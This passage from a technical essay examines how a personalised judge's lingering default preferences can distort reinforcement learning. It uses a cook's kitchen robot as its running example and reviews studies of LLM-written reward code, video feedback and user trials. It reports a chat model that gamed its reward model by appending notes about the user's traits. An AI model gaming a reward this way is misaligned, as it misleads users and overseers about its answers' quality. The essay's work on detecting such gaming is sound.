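3. The highest of 16 random draws from a standard bell curve averages 1.77, so the winning score averages 1.77 √(1 + k² + 2kc).

Putting the winning score into step 2 gives

expected gain in u = 1.77 (1 + kc) / √(1 + k² + 2kc)

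A judge with no remaining pull would give the full 1.77. The table shows the gain for other judges, along with the share of random pairs of plans that each would rank as the cook does:

| Pull k | Correlation c | Pairs ranked correctly | Gain for the cook | Gain by the default's standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 93% | 1.73 | 1.60 |
| 0.5 | −0.8 | 85% | 1.58 | −0.79 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 90% | 1.68 | 1.68 |
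| 1 | −0.8 | 60% | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 1.5 | −0.8 | 43% | −0.38 | 1.34 |

In the last row, the cook would do better with a plan picked at random. This happens whenever c is negative and k exceeds 1/|c|, which is 1.25 here. Choosing from more plans then makes the result worse. With 1,000 plans, the factor rises from 1.77 to 3.24 and her loss grows from 0.38 to 0.70.

A pull of 0.5 does her little harm, even when c is −0.8. But a weak pull can become strong without any change in the judge, because k also depends on how much the plans differ. Suppose the judge gives its default half as much weight as her goal. If hardly any plan puts the four items in order, the plans may vary three times as much by the default's standard as by hers, which makes k 1.5.

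The correlation c can also change during training. The cook agrees with the default on 75 of 100 pairs, so c is about 0.71 in this model, and she would gain 1.63 even with k = 1. Much of that agreement is about spilled milk and open fridges. Once the robot has learned to avoid both, its plans differ mainly in where things go, and c may turn negative. A judge that improved the robot's plans for her early in training can therefore make them worse later.

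Reinforcement learning changes the policy instead of picking from a fixed set of plans, but the outcome depends on the same quantity. *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual objective for training language models as the average score minus β times a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point. Maximising this objective multiplies each outcome's original probability by a factor proportional to exp(score/β). In the model above, this changes the average of u by (1 + kc)/β. With k = 1, the cook gains 1.8/β if c is 0.8 and 0.2/β if c is −0.8. With k = 1.5 and c = −0.8, she loses 0.2/β, and the loss grows if β is smaller, because the penalty on change is then weaker.

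This analysis assumes independent plans, exact bell curves and a judge whose only error is a constant bias. Random errors would shrink both the gains and the losses. Loopholes violate these assumptions more seriously, because an agent can find outcomes that the judge scores far higher than they deserve.

Zhu, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning*, found such a loophole when they trained a chat model with PPO on a personalised Bradley-Terry reward model. The chat model learned to add a short note after its answer that mentioned the user's traits, which raised its score significantly but hardly improved the answer. The judge that evaluated the results also favoured such cues. To address this, they used a judge that writes a critique before scoring helpfulness, personalisation and naturalness, and had the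 chat model revise its answers in response. This raised the 7-billion-parameter model's win rate against GPT-4o from 53 to 64 per cent, although another language model chose the winners.

### Rewards written as code

A language model can also turn the user's specification into a program before training starts. The program then calculates every reward, so training needs no calls to a judge.

Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, had GPT-4o write such programs for tasks with several subtasks. The prompt described the task, the variables the program could use and how the agent should behave. GPT-4o wrote one reward for choosing the next subtask and another for the actions within it. The first reward can take the previous subtask into account, so it can express a rule such as "fetch a different item from last time", which a reward based only on the current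 state and action can't.

They compared these two-level rewards with ordinary one-level rewards, also written by GPT-4o, and with the task reward alone. The table shows the share of trained policies that reached the highest possible combined score for the task and the specification:

| Simulated task | Specification | Task reward only | One-level reward | Two-level reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivering rescue supplies | Finish one type before starting another; avoid hazards while carrying | 0% | 12.5% | 69.2% |
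| Moving apples and eggs to a sink | Alternate between them; keep away from a stool when handling eggs | 0% | 0% | 62.5% |
| Making a salad | Chop the ingredients in a set order | 0% | 10% | 92.9% |

The salad task resembles the cook's request for a fixed order, and the task reward alone never produced the specified order. The percentages for GPT-4o's rewards cover only policies that completed the task, so the samples are small (13 of 14 for the two-level salad rewards and 1 of 10 for the one-level ones).

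Thirty people, split between the rescue and salad tasks, also watched videos and rated from 1 to 5 how well the agents followed the specification. When the specification was to finish one type of supply first, the two-level agents averaged 4.76 and the one-level agents 2.42. When it was to follow a chopping order, the averages were 4.47 and 1.70. These ratings confirm that the two-level agents followed the specifications. But the researchers wrote the specifications, so no participant rated an agent trained for their own goal.

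#### Rewriting the code after watching the agent

*ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia et al., 2026) puts a model's judgment back into the process, but only between training runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes a reward program, and PPO trains a new policy with it. Gemini 3.1 Pro watches videos of the result and describes how it differs from the request. Claude then compares all the attempts so far, chooses an earlier program and revises it. At the end, the system selects the policy whose recorded description best matches the request.

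ROOT was tested on seven movement tasks with simulated robots, including running forward, crawling sideways like a crab, and making a four-legged robot trot or canter. Three other vision-language models rated posture and coordination from 1 to 5. ROOT averaged 4.14, compared with 3.56 for the best of five other methods that use language models to design rewards. People who compared videos of the crab-crawl, a spider-like creep and the canter preferred ROOT's version in 51 to 63 per cent of their judgments, excluding ties, and the low end of that range is barely better than chance.

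Video feedback on the trained behaviour and a record of earlier attempts both seem to help. On the same three tasks, ROOT averaged 51 per cent on movement measures calculated from the simulator. It averaged 11 per cent without the record and 2 per cent without either.

The model ratings are a poor substitute for such measurements. For the trot, the three models rated ROOT 4.67 and its rival Language2Reward 4.61, but on a measure that combined staying upright, speed, foot contacts and smoothness, ROOT scored 86.8 per cent and Language2Reward 9.8 per cent. An agent trained with a judge that gives high ratings to any plausible-looking trot would have had little reason to learn the right one.

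### Where a default can enter

When a model writes the reward once, as a program, its default preferences can affect which terms it includes or leaves out. If it adds a small bonus for clear surfaces, that bonus applies to every episode, but someone can read the program and delete the line. The program also gives the same reward for the same facts every time, though it can use only the facts that the simulator records.

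A judge that reads every episode can recognise problems nobody foresaw, such as a knife lying loose beside the knife block. But its default can affect any verdict, and deleting one line won't remove it. For most of ROOT's policies, judging every episode would also take at least 20,000 calls each, because they trained for at least 20 million steps in episodes of at most 1,000 steps.

Fixed reward code can still be biased, however. Qian and colleagues add the new rewards to an existing task reward and discard policies that score too low on it. If the task reward rewarded the cook's robot for putting everything away, this filter could discard the policies that leave her four items on the counter. In ROOT, a model expands the user's request before the search begins, and for the trot and pace tasks every reward program must include terms for body height and foot spacing. A preference for ordinary-looking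 movement can also enter through the video feedback and the final selection.

Rubrics need similar care. *When Rubrics Backfire* reports that ordinary-looking rubric edits can shift a judge's preferences, and that this shift can carry over to policies trained on the judge's labels.

### Results checked with the users

Most tests of personalised training use language models in place of users. *P-GenRM* (2026) trained a chat model on scores from a judge conditioned on each user's past choices, and GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini models rated the results. *RDA* (2026), another system for designing rewards, had GPT-4.1 rate videos of the trained agents 60 times per task. Repeating the ratings reduces random error but doesn't correct GPT-4.1's consistent preferences.

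Singh and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the choices of simulated users, so that it could adapt its answers to a few labelled pairs in its prompt, and then tested it with real people. Fifty people labelled their own pairs and compared the adapted answers with those of two other models, without being told which was which. They preferred the adapted answers 68 per cent of the time over those of the original model and 72 per cent of the time over those of a model fine-tuned on a range of viewpoints. With simulated users, the corresponding method had beaten the original model 83 per cent of the time.

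Singh and colleagues call this study preliminary. It had no separate judge, and an answer's implicit reward was how much more probable training had made it. As in the trial of PReF with 28 volunteers, some of the preference may be for answers that are better in general rather than better suited to the user. The simulated users may also represent atypical people poorly, because Singh and colleagues regenerated the data when those users disagreed with one another too much.

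The PReF trial did use a separate reward model, but no policy was trained on it. Shenfeld and colleagues couldn't fine-tune GPT-4o, so they generated many revisions of its answer and used each volunteer's fitted reward to pick one, which is close to best-of-N. Some volunteers preferred the personalised answer almost every time, while others were nearly indifferent. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that the small set of attributes behind the shared rewards may not have covered what the indifferent group cared about.

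*Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), a study of assistive robots for people with paralysis, comes closer to the cook's situation. Ten participants reviewed robot behaviour that a language model had derived from their own feedback, and they overwhelmingly agreed that settings such as the robot's speed and distance suited them. But the language model wrote the behaviour directly as decision trees, so no training process could exploit a judge's errors.

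None of these recent experiments trained a policy on a separate judge conditioned on one real person and then asked that person about the result. Kwon and colleagues did so on a small scale in a 2023 pilot, in which ten participants rated agents trained from their own labels. Measuring a judge's accuracy on labelled pairs can't replace this test, because Ma and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.37 between benchmark rank and PPO results for six reward models.

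### Checks before and during training

Before training, the cook can keep 20 default-opposed pairs out of the judge's prompt and its training data, and use them to test the judge. If the judge gets 18 right, its true accuracy on such pairs could be anywhere from about 70 to 97 per cent, so the result can't rule out a remaining pull toward its defaults. The pairs are more useful for detecting changes. Software can rerun them after every edit to the rubric, the profile or the underlying model, and a drop from 18 to 12 is a good reason not to start training.

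During training, she should review the episodes with the highest scores, because these influence the policy most. A random sample could easily miss a rare loophole. For a fairer comparison, software can show her the best-scoring of 16 kitchens beside a random one, both unlabelled. In the model above, with k = 1, she would prefer the judge's pick about 92 per cent of the time (roughly 18 of 20 comparisons) if c is 0.8, and 66 per cent (roughly 13 of 20) if c is −0.8. With k = 1.5 and c = −0.8, she would prefer it about 39 per cent of the time (roughly 8 of 20).

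Her early labels describe kitchens that the robot may no longer produce, so she also needs to label new ones as training goes on. Some of the new pairs should be ones that the conditioned and unconditioned judges rank differently, since these show where the conditioning has gone too far. Others should be pairs that both judges rank the same way, especially pairs that differ in where objects are placed, because a remaining default shows up when the judges agree with each other and she disagrees. At just under a minute per label, ten new pairs at each of five stages would take her less than an hour. Any label given to the judge can no longer be used to test it.

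If the judge's scores keep rising while the cook's approval falls, the software should restore an earlier policy. She may not notice the decline without help. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), people corrected an agent that collects coloured balls on a grid, then decided whether an updated version was better. They tended to assume that their feedback had helped. They were significantly better at spotting harmful updates when they saw the old and new versions side by side in a situation where the two versions' scores differed most.

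Solomon and colleagues could find that situation because they knew the true value of every ball. Nobody has a formula for true value in the cook's kitchen, but software can look for the evenings when the old and new policies leave the counter most different. The cook can then compare the two results and keep the policy she prefers.
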